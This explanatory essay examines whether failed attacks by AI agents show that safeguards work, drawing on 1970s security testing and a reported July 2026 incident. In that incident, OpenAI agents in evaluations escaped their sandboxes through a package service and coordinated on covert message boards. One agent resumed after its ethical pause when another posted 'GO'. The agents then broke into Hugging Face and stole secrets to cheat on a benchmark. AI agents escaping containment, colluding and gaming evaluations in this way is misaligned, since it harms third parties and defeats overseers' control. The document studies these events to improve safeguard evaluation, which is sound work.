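# Failed Attacks by AI Agents as Evidence That Safeguards Work

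## What an attack log contains and what it is asked to prove

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It picks an action, carries it out with a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and picks the next action, until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. During ordinary work, some agents try to use files, networks or permissions that their operators have closed to them, and testers sometimes have agents do this deliberately. A failed attempt usually leaves a log, which people may treat as evidence that the barrier works. Whether it is good evidence has become a practical question since July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and since developers began to have agents test their containment continuously.

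A safeguard is any measure that serves to prevent, detect or limit harmful actions, such as an access rule that closes a folder, a classifier that screens requests, or a monitor that watches what the agent does. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. An attempt is one run in which an agent acts against a safeguard, whether or not anyone told it to. A red team is a group of people or models that attacks a system to test it.

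The log of one attempt is its transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what such logs can contain: the instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Not every log has all of these, and the model's reasoning in particular is missing for some models and setups. This matters a good deal when trying to work out why an agent stopped.

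### Thirty lines that end in "permission denied"

In an invented case, a company asks an agent to repair a failing test in its billing software and tells it to stay inside the project folder. The agent runs the test and finds that a settings file is missing. In its reasoning, it notes that the administrator's folder probably contains a copy. It runs a command to read that copy, and the operating system returns "permission denied". The agent then tells its user that the file is unavailable, suggests a workaround and stops. The transcript is perhaps thirty lines long.

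The obvious reading, that the agent overstepped and the access rule held, may well be right, but quite different situations could have produced the same thirty lines. Whoever set up the sandbox may have made a mistake, so that the agent would have got the same message for any file, including the ones it needed for its job. A second copy of the settings file may have been in an open folder nearby, where the agent never looked. Or the agent may have been able to find another route easily, but stopped because it had been told to stay in the project folder. In that case the agent's belated obedience helped protect the file, though a reader would credit the access rule. The logged reasoning might help identify this last situation, but nothing in the transcript would show whether a second copy existed.

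Counting such events is easy. Dubois and colleagues list "permission denied" among the standard error messages that a simple text search can find, so anyone with a large archive could produce a figure like "4,000 denied attempts" in an afternoon. Working out what the figure means takes much longer, as their worked example illustrates. They ran agents ten times on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and the scores were lower than they expected. In some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A keyword search for refusals found a few cases but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways.

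That test measured ability and involved no safeguard. Still, a low score and a failed attack have the same weakness as evidence, because each shows that the agent did not reach the goal but not why. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recommends going back to the transcripts to find the reason. Its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives bugs and refusals as examples of failures that may not reflect what an agent can do.

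### Three claims

People can draw at least three conclusions from the billing transcript, and it is easy to slide from one to the next without noticing.

The narrowest claim is that *this safeguard stopped this attempt*. It concerns a single past event, and it is true if, without the access rule, the agent would have read the file.

A broader claim is that *the safeguard stops this attacker generally*, meaning that the same agent, with the same tools and budget, would keep failing if it tried again, even a hundred times, or started from a different folder.

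The broadest claim, and usually the one an operator needs, is that *the safeguard will stop future attackers*. These attackers might include stronger models, models with better tools, and people who have read about how the safeguard works. The system they attack will also have changed.

The evidence is the same thirty lines each time. Whatever extra confidence the broader claims deserve has to come from somewhere else.

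### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument from failed attacks to a working safeguard needs six premises:

1. The record is complete and genuine.
2. The attempts that someone examined are representative of the attempts that agents made.
3. The agent was trying.
4. The agent was able to find a way in if one existed.
5. The safeguard caused the failure.
6. Later attackers and systems resemble those in the test.

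The three claims do not need all of them equally.

| Premise | It stopped this attempt | It stops this attacker generally | It will stop future attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and genuine record | needed | needed | needed |
| Representative attempts | not needed | needed | needed |
| The agent was trying | not needed | needed | needed |
| The agent was able | not needed | needed only if "generally" allows for more time or better tools | needed |
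| The safeguard caused the failure | needed | needed | needed |
| Later cases are similar | not needed | not needed | needed |

The narrow claim that the access rule stopped a particular attempt requires only that the log is accurate and that the rule caused the denial. The claim holds however little effort or skill went into the attempt.

To claim that a safeguard would stop the same attacker in general, we also need to know how hard the attacker tried. An agent that made one brief attempt might try harder under a different instruction or with more at stake in the task. We also need to know whether the transcript is representative, because it may be the mildest of fifty in the archive.

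How much the agent's ability matters depends on which attackers the claim covers. If the claim covers only this agent with these tools and this budget, ability hardly matters to the forecast. An agent that is bad at finding files will probably fail again tomorrow, so the prediction that it won't get in will probably be correct, though much of the reason is the agent's weakness. Ability matters a great deal if the claim also covers the same model with a larger budget or better tools, and it is essential if the claim covers future attackers, because a weak agent's failure doesn't show what a strong one will do.

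The argument rests on premises about effort, ability and cause. If a way in had existed, an agent that was trying and was able to find it would have got through. The agent did not get through, and the safeguard is what stopped it, so there was no way in. This inference is valid, and if the premise about ability were literally true, it would also follow that later attackers would fail, however clever, for as long as the system stayed the same. But nobody can establish that the premise is literally true of any real attacker. Testers can sometimes support the weaker premise that the agent would *probably* have found a way in of a certain kind, which leads to a correspondingly weaker conclusion.

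The premise that the attacker was trying is especially hard to rely on in AI control evaluations, which test safeguards on the assumption that the model itself may be the attacker. Such a model might also hold back during the test, so its failures are weaker evidence that the safeguards work unless the testers have another reason to think it was trying.

### Tiger teams in the 1970s

The same reasoning applies to human attackers. People working in computer security faced this problem about fifty years ago and were blunt about it.

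In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share the same computers, so it commissioned a panel of experts to plan the necessary research. "Tiger teams", an early name for red teams, had already been breaking into military and commercial systems for some time. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), called their value questionable because the results depended so heavily on the team members' quality and experience. When a team gets in, the owners can repair the flaw it found, but they have no assurance that it was the only one. Anderson argued that if the team fails to get in, all anyone can say about the system's security is that it is "unknown".

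Anderson was rejecting the premise about ability, one of the six. The report also says that no known tiger team had yet failed, so the panel was judging failed attacks without knowing of any.

Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who managed that study, later worked with his colleague Paul Karger to test Multics, a time-sharing operating system with a much better security design than its competitors. Karger and Schell (1974) wrote in *Multics Security Evaluation* that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that they don't, which is how security engineers still put it. They also rejected what critics came to call "penetrate and patch", the habit of inviting an attack, repairing whatever the attackers found and declaring the system improved. They thought the weakness lay in the design of the operating systems of the day, and that patches could not fix it. They wanted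 assurance to come from the design, through a "reference monitor" that checks every access to data, that users cannot tamper with, and that is small enough for someone to prove correct.

Karger and Schell's work on Multics shows how failed attacks can mislead. They wrote a program, the "subverter", to look for random faults in the security hardware. About once a minute it ran one of 22 tests, most of them operations that the machine should refuse. It ran roughly 69,000 tests over 1,100 hours, and no security component broke down. While experimenting with the same program, however, they noticed that an unusual arrangement of instructions made the processor skip its access check. According to the manufacturer, a hardware modification at one site had introduced the error, which then spread to the machines at all the other sites. The 1,100 hours of testing were good evidence about random breakdowns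 but very poor evidence about design errors, because a machine with such an error will correctly refuse everything else until somebody tries the one arrangement that exposes it.

In the other episode, the attack failed. In June 1972 the team found a software flaw and tried to exploit it, but their program listing was out of date, so the attempt crashed the whole system. The maintenance staff, who did not know about the test, attributed the crash to a disk read error. The flaw was real, and no safeguard had stopped the attack. Anyone who later searched the site's records for failed break-ins would have missed this attempt.

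### Writing down what was not confirmed

The more constructive response came from Clark Weissman at the System Development Corporation, a software contractor. He devised the flaw hypothesis method, in which testers list the flaws they suspect before attacking. Richard Linde's 1975 paper on penetrating operating systems became one of the standard descriptions of the method.

Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes the mature version of the method. The team studies the system and fills in a sheet for each flaw it suspects, drawing on sources such as past break-ins, unclear parts of the design and awkward interfaces between components. It ranks the sheets by how likely the flaw is, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to check. It then judges each suspicion true, false or untested. The team does most of this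 work by reading code and documents, and rarely runs live attacks because they are expensive. When it confirms a flaw, it considers whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere and fills in new sheets for those suspicions. Finally, it recommends repairs.

"Untested" is the useful category here. Weissman estimates that an analyst gets through only about ten to twenty sheets a month, and teams usually look only at the suspicions they rank high or medium. The rest stay on file as open questions. A log of denied attempts contains only what the attackers tried and doesn't list what they might have tried but didn't.

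A graduate class at the University of Michigan applied the method to the university's own operating system and published the results in 1980 in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues). The twelve students wrote a report on every suspected flaw, "whether eventually confirmed or not", so that there would be a central record of the areas they had checked. They also gave reasons for what they skipped. For example, they spent little time on the code that handles input and output, which had been a rich source of flaws in other systems. On this system, an attacker would have had to defeat the main protections before being able to interfere with that code. Because the students wrote down their reasoning, a later reader can challenge it. The record covers only the flaws they thought of, and Hebbard and colleagues warned that no such study can guarantee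 that it has found all the flaws, or even any given fraction of them.

Weissman agreed that testing cannot show a system to be flawless, but he thought a good test could set a rough lower bound on the knowledge and practice an intruder would need to get in. That is much more informative than Anderson's "unknown", though the two positions differ less than they seem to. Anderson was asking whether a failed attack can certify a system against any malicious user, and his answer to that question still seems right. Weissman's claim is more modest, and only someone who knows how skilled the attackers were and what they examined can set the bound. For the agent in the billing example, that would mean finding out how good it is at locating a file when it has every reason to look, and the thirty lines of its transcript contain almost nothing on that.

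## Failed attempts before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The billing transcript stops after thirty lines, so nobody can tell what the agent would have done with more time. The break-in at Hugging Face is more informative because investigators published what the agents tried over more than two months, what failed, and what the same agents or others did next. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026.

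OpenAI trained and tested its agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service that it ran on its own network. Artifactory could download packages from the internet for the agents, and many agents shared a single login to it. An agent therefore stayed offline only if network controls blocked its direct connections and Artifactory fetched nothing for it except software packages.

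### An attack that left a file behind

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, the agent attacked Artifactory to try to reach the internet through it. The attack failed, but during it the agent wrote a file to the service.

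The network controls kept the first agent offline, and the package service withstood its attack even though the agent was plainly trying. OpenAI does not say why the attack failed. On 26 May, other agents used the same general kind of attack on the same service and got online. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the service had become weaker in the meantime, so it was probably vulnerable all along and the first agent had not found the version of the attack that worked. If the log had ended with the first attack, most readers would have found it mildly reassuring.

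The stray file deserved more attention than the failure because it showed that an agent could leave something where other agents could read it. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking whether anyone had a copy, though it thought this probably wouldn't work. On 13 May other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. The notes grew into a message board, and information on the board helped agents reach the internet on 26 May.

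OpenAI does not claim that the 12 May agent had seen the file from 8 May. The shared login gave both agents permission to write, so neither needed to exploit a flaw. Someone who checked only whether attacks had succeeded would have missed this, because leaving a note was not an attack.

Accounts also differ on when the probing began. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. It starts with a new training run on 7 May and the failed attack a day later, which fits the narrative in OpenAI's report. Yet the list of events at the end of that report gives 20 April as the date of the first file that agents are known to have written to Artifactory. That file may have been innocent. But if the run in the talk began on 7 May, the file must have come from another run, so the failure of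 8 May may not have been the first.

### Administrator access, an outage and a restart

On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access to it. They were being evaluated with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced this to the evaluation and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

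The monitoring tool seems to have worked on 27 June, when it raised an alert and people investigated and found the cause. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue. Finding the cause may have led to that advice, because people expect agents in a hacking test to scan networks. But the agents kept control of the service for another week. A different team at OpenAI had already noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the technical report as an account of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

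This phase ended after the agents' traffic accidentally overloaded Artifactory and brought it down on 4 July. Responders who investigated on 5 July found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and restricted the requests that agents could make. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or why it mattered, although other responders had identified it nine days earlier.

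Shortly before 13:00 UTC on 6 July, about twelve hours after engineers had fixed the rebuilt service, it refused three requests for outside addresses. These refusals look more like proof of a successful repair than any other failure in the incident, but agents later reached an outside website through the same service. They did so at 00:06 on 8 July, about 35 hours after the refusals and after the hacking evaluations had resumed on 7 July.

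Three refusals would be weak evidence in any case, and the timing makes them weaker. The hacking evaluations were still on hold when the requests arrived, so the requests probably came from agents doing other work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a launch of tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, some of which ran for days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the agents that looked for a way out had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and those with the largest reasoning budgets were especially likely to join in. The repaired service had never faced anything like this while it was refusing requests.

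OpenAI's summary says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox but does not describe the tests. By the end of 8 July, the agents also had a new message board in another part of the same service. The repairs had removed the old messages and the shared login, but agents could still leave marks that other agents could read.

### The refusal of 9 July

On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection.

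This refusal is much better evidence that safeguards work than the three of 6 July. The agent was obviously trying, it had just shown considerable skill, and the control kept working after the agent had taken over the machine. A reader who stopped at this line would have had decent grounds for believing that the safeguard caused the failure.

The agent then got online through Artifactory. Other agents had been getting out that way since the early hours of 8 July, so a usable route existed while the network controls were blocking this agent. OpenAI does not say how long the agent took to find the route, or whether it got the idea from the message board. The controls had blocked the agent when it had tried only the direct route, and its skill at taking over a machine was little evidence of which routes it had already tried.

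The outbound controls blocked the direct connection, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they later let one through. The narrow claim that this safeguard stopped this attempt is therefore true. But OpenAI needed the agent to stay offline, and that depended on Artifactory as much as on the outbound controls.

The agents also tried and failed for several days to regain administrator rights on Artifactory. They obtained ordinary access to the rebuilt service on 9 July, but did not become administrators until the morning of 13 July, when they found a different flaw. The repair of the June flaw seems to have held throughout, but it gained OpenAI little more than a week. That delay probably overstates how well the service resisted attack, because from 11 July most of the agents on the message board were busy with Hugging Face.

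The incident doesn't show that a failed attempt usually comes before a breach, though telling it in this order can give that impression. The investigators worked backwards from a break-in, so they mostly describe failed attempts that helped lead to it. OpenAI covers most of the others in one sentence about "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities". Some of those attempts may have been stopped by barriers that would have held for years.

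### Barriers inside Hugging Face

Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using credentials people had left exposed online and flaws in how the company processed datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to cheat on the ExploitGym evaluation by finding solutions or clues about how it was scored.

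Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's own timeline, reconstructs about 17,600 actions and concludes that most of them failed. A random sample of fifty actions would have shown mainly failures, even though the break-in succeeded. The agents still needed only 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from a first foothold to full control of a production machine, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

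Some of the failures barely set the agents back. On 10 July, Hugging Face blocked several agents as bots because their connections came from an OpenAI server, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents began looking for workarounds. Later, an allowlist (a list of approved addresses) stopped an agent from making Hugging Face's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The agent gave up on that approach and got in through the same data-loading component by two other routes. The security company Anzenna reviewed the timeline to see which controls held and which failed. It counts the allowlist among those that held, but adds that this "bought a single move".

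Hugging Face's cloud permissions were more effective. According to Anzenna, they denied every call that would have changed the company's cloud resources. The lack of damage is harder to interpret because the agent was also fairly cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

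The refusals are still decent evidence about the permissions, but an agent in that frame of mind might have done little damage even without them. The permissions also covered only the cloud account. Agents did make changes inside Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of machines that run its services, and on 12 July they started their own workloads in two of them.

One agent was running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, without its usual safeguards. It took temporary credentials from a compromised server and used them to request a wider view of the cluster and access to its secrets, the passwords and keys that a cluster stores for its programs. The cluster denied both requests. Read alone, the transcript shows access rules limiting an intruder who was already inside, and the rules did limit what those credentials could do. But agents running an unreleased research model, which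 did most of the attacking, had other credentials. On 11 and 12 July they read production secrets, including keys to Hugging Face's code repositories and its private network.

The agents hardly tested the other barriers, so there is no way to know whether those were just as good or much worse. The database behind Hugging Face's main platform accepted connections only from approved origins. Anzenna counts this barrier as having held because two connection attempts timed out. The agents may have found easier targets, since a different internal database opened with a password they could read on a server they already controlled.

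### Attempts that stopped short

The agents also failed in ways that are hard to credit to any barrier. On 9 July they began trying to replace a trusted software image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run) in Artifactory with one of their own. The image belonged to a hacking exercise, and an agent could have completed its task if its target had run the substitute. The replacement worked, so a system requesting the trusted image from Artifactory could have received the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran it.

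According to OpenAI, the substitute could have run automatically if the evaluation system had created or restarted one of the target machines at the right time. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that tried to make this happen by volunteering to crash their own targets to see whether a modified one would load. An agent that did this would almost certainly fail its own task if the experiment didn't work. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had tampered with. They never saw the attempt succeed, and they do not say what went wrong. Nobody has identified a safeguard that stopped it, so the episode does not show that a safeguard worked.

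On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main code. Opening it caused the repository's automated checks to run the agents' code, which sent a signal out over the network. Someone later closed the request without merging it and deleted the branch, and the change never reached a release. OpenAI does not say who closed it, so the closure does not establish that a reviewer caught the intrusion. The agents may have wanted only the signal, in which case the attempt succeeded before the request was closed.

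In another case, an agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. If the log had ended at the pause, it would have shown an agent that stopped even though nothing was blocking it. Some agents did stop for good. OpenAI's summary quotes several that read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part.

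One agent, which was coordinating hundreds of others, sent some of them to find a connection between Hugging Face's network and the machines that ran the ExploitGym targets. They found none, probably because none existed, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack. A search of the logs for failed attempts to reach the targets through Hugging Face would turn up this work, but it would not be evidence about the barriers protecting the targets.

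### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not been discussing that many of them would run out of budget together. Activity had therefore already dropped sharply when Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of those agents got an error message, assumed the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

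The lockout seems to have worked, but by then the group of agents had shrunk and lost its organisers. Some of the remaining agents did not realise that anyone was keeping them out. No one knows whether the lockout would have held on the afternoon of 11 July, when hundreds of agents were attacking and sharing what they learned.

A similar doubt applies to the data that the agents left alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the apps that users host on the platform. According to a later company summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents reached customer content in only five datasets. The names and files of all five suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark, which was the material the agents were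 looking for. Other customers' data may have been well protected, but the attack did little to test that protection because the agents had no use for the data.

The lockout did not affect the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July. That day, agents in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Other agents took full control of an underlying machine and then entered the surrounding cluster. At 16:35 UTC, a workload they had created failed to open a copy of another machine's disk, but a second workload succeeded shortly afterwards. OpenAI's responders, who had received an alert around noon, began shutting down the evaluation at 17:37.

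## Finding out why an attempt failed

In 2022 a large US infrastructure organisation asked the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to test its network by attacking it. The organisation gave CISA's red team two specialised servers as targets, which CISA calls "sensitive business systems". During the three-month test, the team took full control of workstations that connected to the servers, but it never got into either server (CISA, 2023).

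At SBS 2, a prompt for a second login code stopped the team, and the attack phase ended before the team could try to get around it. Another attempt to log in to SBS 2 failed "for unknown reasons". At SBS 1, the team had a "seemingly viable plan" but ran out of time to carry it out.

A count of break-ins would not distinguish the two servers, since the team got into neither. But the login prompt demonstrably stopped an attempt on SBS 2, while the only thing that clearly stopped the team at SBS 1 was running out of time. CISA also praises the way the organisation had separated both servers from the rest of its network, and that separation may well have used up some of the team's time. A real intruder would probably have had more time, though, because the team saw no sign during this phase that the organisation had noticed it and might remove it.

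The servers' login records would have been little help in explaining the failures. SBS 2 would presumably have recorded two failed logins, and SBS 1 nothing, because the team never got as far as trying to log in. CISA could tell the cases apart because the attackers were its own people, who wrote down why they had stopped and said so when they didn't know. With an AI agent, someone usually has to work out the cause from the transcript afterwards.

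### Seven causes and the traces they leave

An agent's attempt can fail for at least seven reasons. Each tends to leave a recognisable trace but is easy to confuse with something else.

| Cause | Typical trace in the transcript | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard blocked it | A denial that matches a rule the operator set, often followed by other attempts | Broken tools |
| Refusal | An apology or a mention of policy, with few real actions | Exhausted budget, if the run continues anyway |
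| Early surrender | A summary of progress, a request for help or a claim that the task can't be done, with budget left over | Impossible task |
| Lack of skill | A sensible plan with faulty commands, the same failed step over and over, or forgotten discoveries | A strong safeguard |
| Exhausted budget | A log that breaks off while the agent is still making progress | Lack of skill |
| Broken tools | "Command not found", timeouts, cut-off output | A block by the safeguard |
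| Impossible task | Many different attempts, none of which gets any closer | A strong safeguard |

A failed attack is evidence that a safeguard works only if the safeguard blocked it. Some operators count a model's safety training as a safeguard, in which case a refusal is evidence for the training, but it is still not evidence about the sandbox.

More than one cause can contribute to a failure, as the login prompt and the deadline both did at SBS 2. An agent that underperforms on purpose could produce most of these traces.

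The error message alone often doesn't show why an attempt failed. Dubois and colleagues count "permission denied" as a sign of trouble with an agent's tools, which makes sense in a test of ability. In a test of a sandbox, the same message may mean that the sandbox worked. To classify it, a reader has to know what the operator intended the agent to have access to.

### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

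When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed one of its own hacking tests, it found that refusals can badly distort results. The institute had run nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles where the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. The tasks ranged from novice to expert level, and each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B, and were released between February 2024 and May 2025.

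Every agent worked in a sandboxed Linux machine with five tools, one of which checked whether a proposed flag was correct. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, the transcript outgrew what the model could read at once, or the model had used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write). The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

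Staff first read some of the failed transcripts from ten of the tasks, then measured the whole collection, starting with length. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and the ones with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", so their length was not evidence of a persistent attacker.

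B4 usually typed this apology into the tool for checking flags. The apology was not the flag, so the attempt carried on and B4 apologised again. B4 called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

If there had been a safeguard between the agent and the flags, the score sheet would have shown more than 200 failed attacks by B4. Those attacks consisted almost entirely of apologies, and the safeguard would have had practically nothing to do with any of the failures.

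AISI was measuring ability, so overlooking the refusals would have made the model seem weaker than it was. When the test is of a safeguard, overlooking refusals makes the safeguard seem stronger than it is. Both mistakes are reassuring, which is probably partly why they are easy to make.

Another model, B5, was the newest from its developer. About 10% of its transcripts contained a stock refusal, and 31% contained a warning that the request had violated the developer's usage policy. An attempt that ended with such a warning ran into the developer's safeguard, not one on the machine the agent was attacking, so an attacker using another developer's model would not encounter it. B5 still shared the top score, because a model that gets ten attempts at a task can waste several and solve it anyway.

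AISI did not fix the refusals and rerun the test, so nobody knows how many more tasks B4 would have solved without them. It examined only some transcripts in detail. The percentages also describe models that are now old, and each developer's newest model in the study hardly ever triggered the checks for refusing or giving up that AISI ran on a sample of tasks.

### Why searching for "sorry" was not enough

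AISI could find B4's refusals with a simple text search because B4 kept repeating itself. Dubois and colleagues were less lucky with the low hacking scores that they were trying to explain. Their seven-step method is largely a way of getting from "some of these agents seem to be refusing" to a number that someone else could check. In their example, the steps go like this:

1. *Define the purpose.* They wanted to know whether anything had made their hacking results invalid.
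2. *Prepare a database.* They collected the logs, removed empty and incomplete runs, and put the rest into a common format.
3. *Explore the logs.* They read a sample of the low scorers, which is where they first noticed the refusals.
4. *Refine the question.* "Can we trust the results?" became "are agents failing because they refuse?", which has an answer that someone can look for in a transcript.
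5. *Develop a scanner.* They wrote instructions for a language model to read each transcript and classify it.
6. *Validate the scanner.* They compared its labels with a researcher's.
7. *Use the results.* They counted refusals for each model, and could then rerun the affected tasks.

The second step needs some care when studying safeguards. An attack that crashes the system may leave an incomplete run, which a routine clean-up would then delete. The 1972 attack on Multics probably would have left such a run.

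A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", tried before the scanner was built, missed some of the refusals. An agent can refuse in other words, or without saying so at all, by drifting off the subject or keeping busy with something irrelevant. The search can also match text that isn't a refusal, since an agent that is "not able" to connect to a server is reporting a fault.

The scanner sorted transcripts into four classes. In the first, the agent made an honest effort. In a *partial* refusal, it objected at some point but still made real progress. In an *indirect* refusal, it avoided the task without saying so. In a *critical* refusal, it kept refusing and never attempted the task. Dubois and colleagues had the scanner read whole transcripts because a model that refuses at first may comply later. If it had stopped at the first refusal, it would have counted those runs as refusals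 and missed the attack that followed.

Early versions of the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading. After repairs, the scanner assigned the same class as the researcher in 99% of 400 test cases.

While checking the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models abandoned a task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that something was wrong with their environment. They decided to count it as an indirect refusal when a model gave up on a task as unsolvable. This is reasonable when the claim is an excuse. When the claim is true, the scanner will label an honest report of a broken test as a refusal, and a researcher reading the same transcript may well agree with that label. The 99% score shows that the scanner labels transcripts much as a person does, but the transcript alone doesn't show whether the task had a solution.

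Reading transcripts at this scale is at least affordable. AISI had a language model check 90 failed transcripts, ten from each of the nine models it tested, for about £30 per question. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one question would cost roughly £2,000, and probably less because the successful runs were shorter.

### Agents that gave up

It is hard to tell whether an agent gave up or ran out of budget, because the software that runs it affects how the run ends. In AISI's test, whenever a model replied without using a tool, the software sent it a message to continue. A model that had given up therefore stayed in the test until it hit one of the limits. Every failed attempt in the study formally ended this way, even where B4 had apologised. Treating the recorded reason for stopping as the cause of failure would therefore have attributed every failure to a lack of budget.

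*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in real software and asked them to write an input that would trigger each one. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on fewer than 3% of the flaws, while the best combination of model and settings reached 22% on a smaller sample. Wang and colleagues found that o4-mini often asked the user to confirm what it was about to do and then stopped. The test was automated, so there was no user to answer, but in ordinary use somebody would probably have told it to go ahead.

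They did not see this habit in the other ten models, though agents did sometimes ask for information they could have worked out from the code. Other runs failed because the agent used all 100 of its steps on something that wasn't working, or printed files so large that they crowded out the other information it was trying to track. Some agents reported success when they had failed.

An agent's own explanation for giving up can be persuasive. A1, one of the models in AISI's study, wrote long farewell letters. In one that opens "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration", it said the task was hopeless because an essential program file was missing.

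AISI read the letter as resignation, and the rest of the model's behaviour supports that. But the letter would look the same if the file really had been missing because of a set-up mistake, or if the task was meant to be done without it. Somebody would have to inspect the test environment to find out. It would also help to know whether another model had solved the same task.

The agents' actions were a better guide than their messages. AISI plotted message length against tool use on ten tasks that no model had solved. For A1 and two of developer B's models, the messages got longer as the attempt went on, and the agents had stopped running commands during the stretches of long messages. These models' typical message was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. The same check would work on an agent that claims a barrier has defeated it. If its last fifty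 messages contain summaries but no commands, the agent had stopped attacking the barrier by then.

### Agents that weren't good enough

In many failed attempts, the agent sincerely tries to succeed and neither refuses nor gives up. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, studied 200 transcripts of penetration tests, 40 from each of five agent systems. A penetration test is an authorised attack meant to find a system's weaknesses. Two researchers sorted the failures independently and then discussed their disagreements.

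Of the failures, 42% were classed as *capability gaps*, in which the agent worked out a correct approach but failed to carry it out, often because it got a command wrong or lacked the right tool. The other 58% were classed as *complexity barriers*, in which the agent had already used its tools successfully but mismanaged the attack. Some agents forgot passwords they had found earlier. Others committed to one line of attack too soon, or kept gathering information and never acted on it.

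The causes of failure depended on how many steps the attack required. On web exercises that take one to three steps, most failures were due to capability gaps. On a simulated company network, where an attacker has to chain five to ten steps, 79% of failures were due to complexity barriers.

Knowing whether an agent failed because of a capability gap, such as missing tools or manuals, or because it lost track of a long attack helps in estimating how long a barrier will last. Tools and manuals are easy to add, so a barrier that has only faced agents with capability gaps may soon face a much better attacker. Losing track of a long attack is harder to fix, although Deng and colleagues built an agent that was considerably better at keeping track.

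Deng and colleagues also tested their classification of failures, which few studies of this kind do. They gave one of the five systems the missing documentation for its tools, and its success rate on the web exercises rose from 27% to 38%. This confirms that a lack of documentation had caused some of the failures, but it is weaker support for the classification as a whole. The documentation reduced the system's failures by only about 15%, from 73% of the exercises to 62%, whereas they say that better tooling resolves 68% of failures on those exercises. The two figures are far apart, but they don't contradict each other, because documentation is only one part of tooling and only one system was tested.

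The two categories also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for refusals, faulty environments or impossible tasks. Perhaps none of the 200 transcripts contained any, but given what AISI found, it seems at least as likely that some did and were counted in one of the two categories. The scheme has no category for a working defence either, which is understandable because the benchmarks are tests for agents to pass. Anyone using the scheme to study a safeguard would have to add that category.

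### Broken environments

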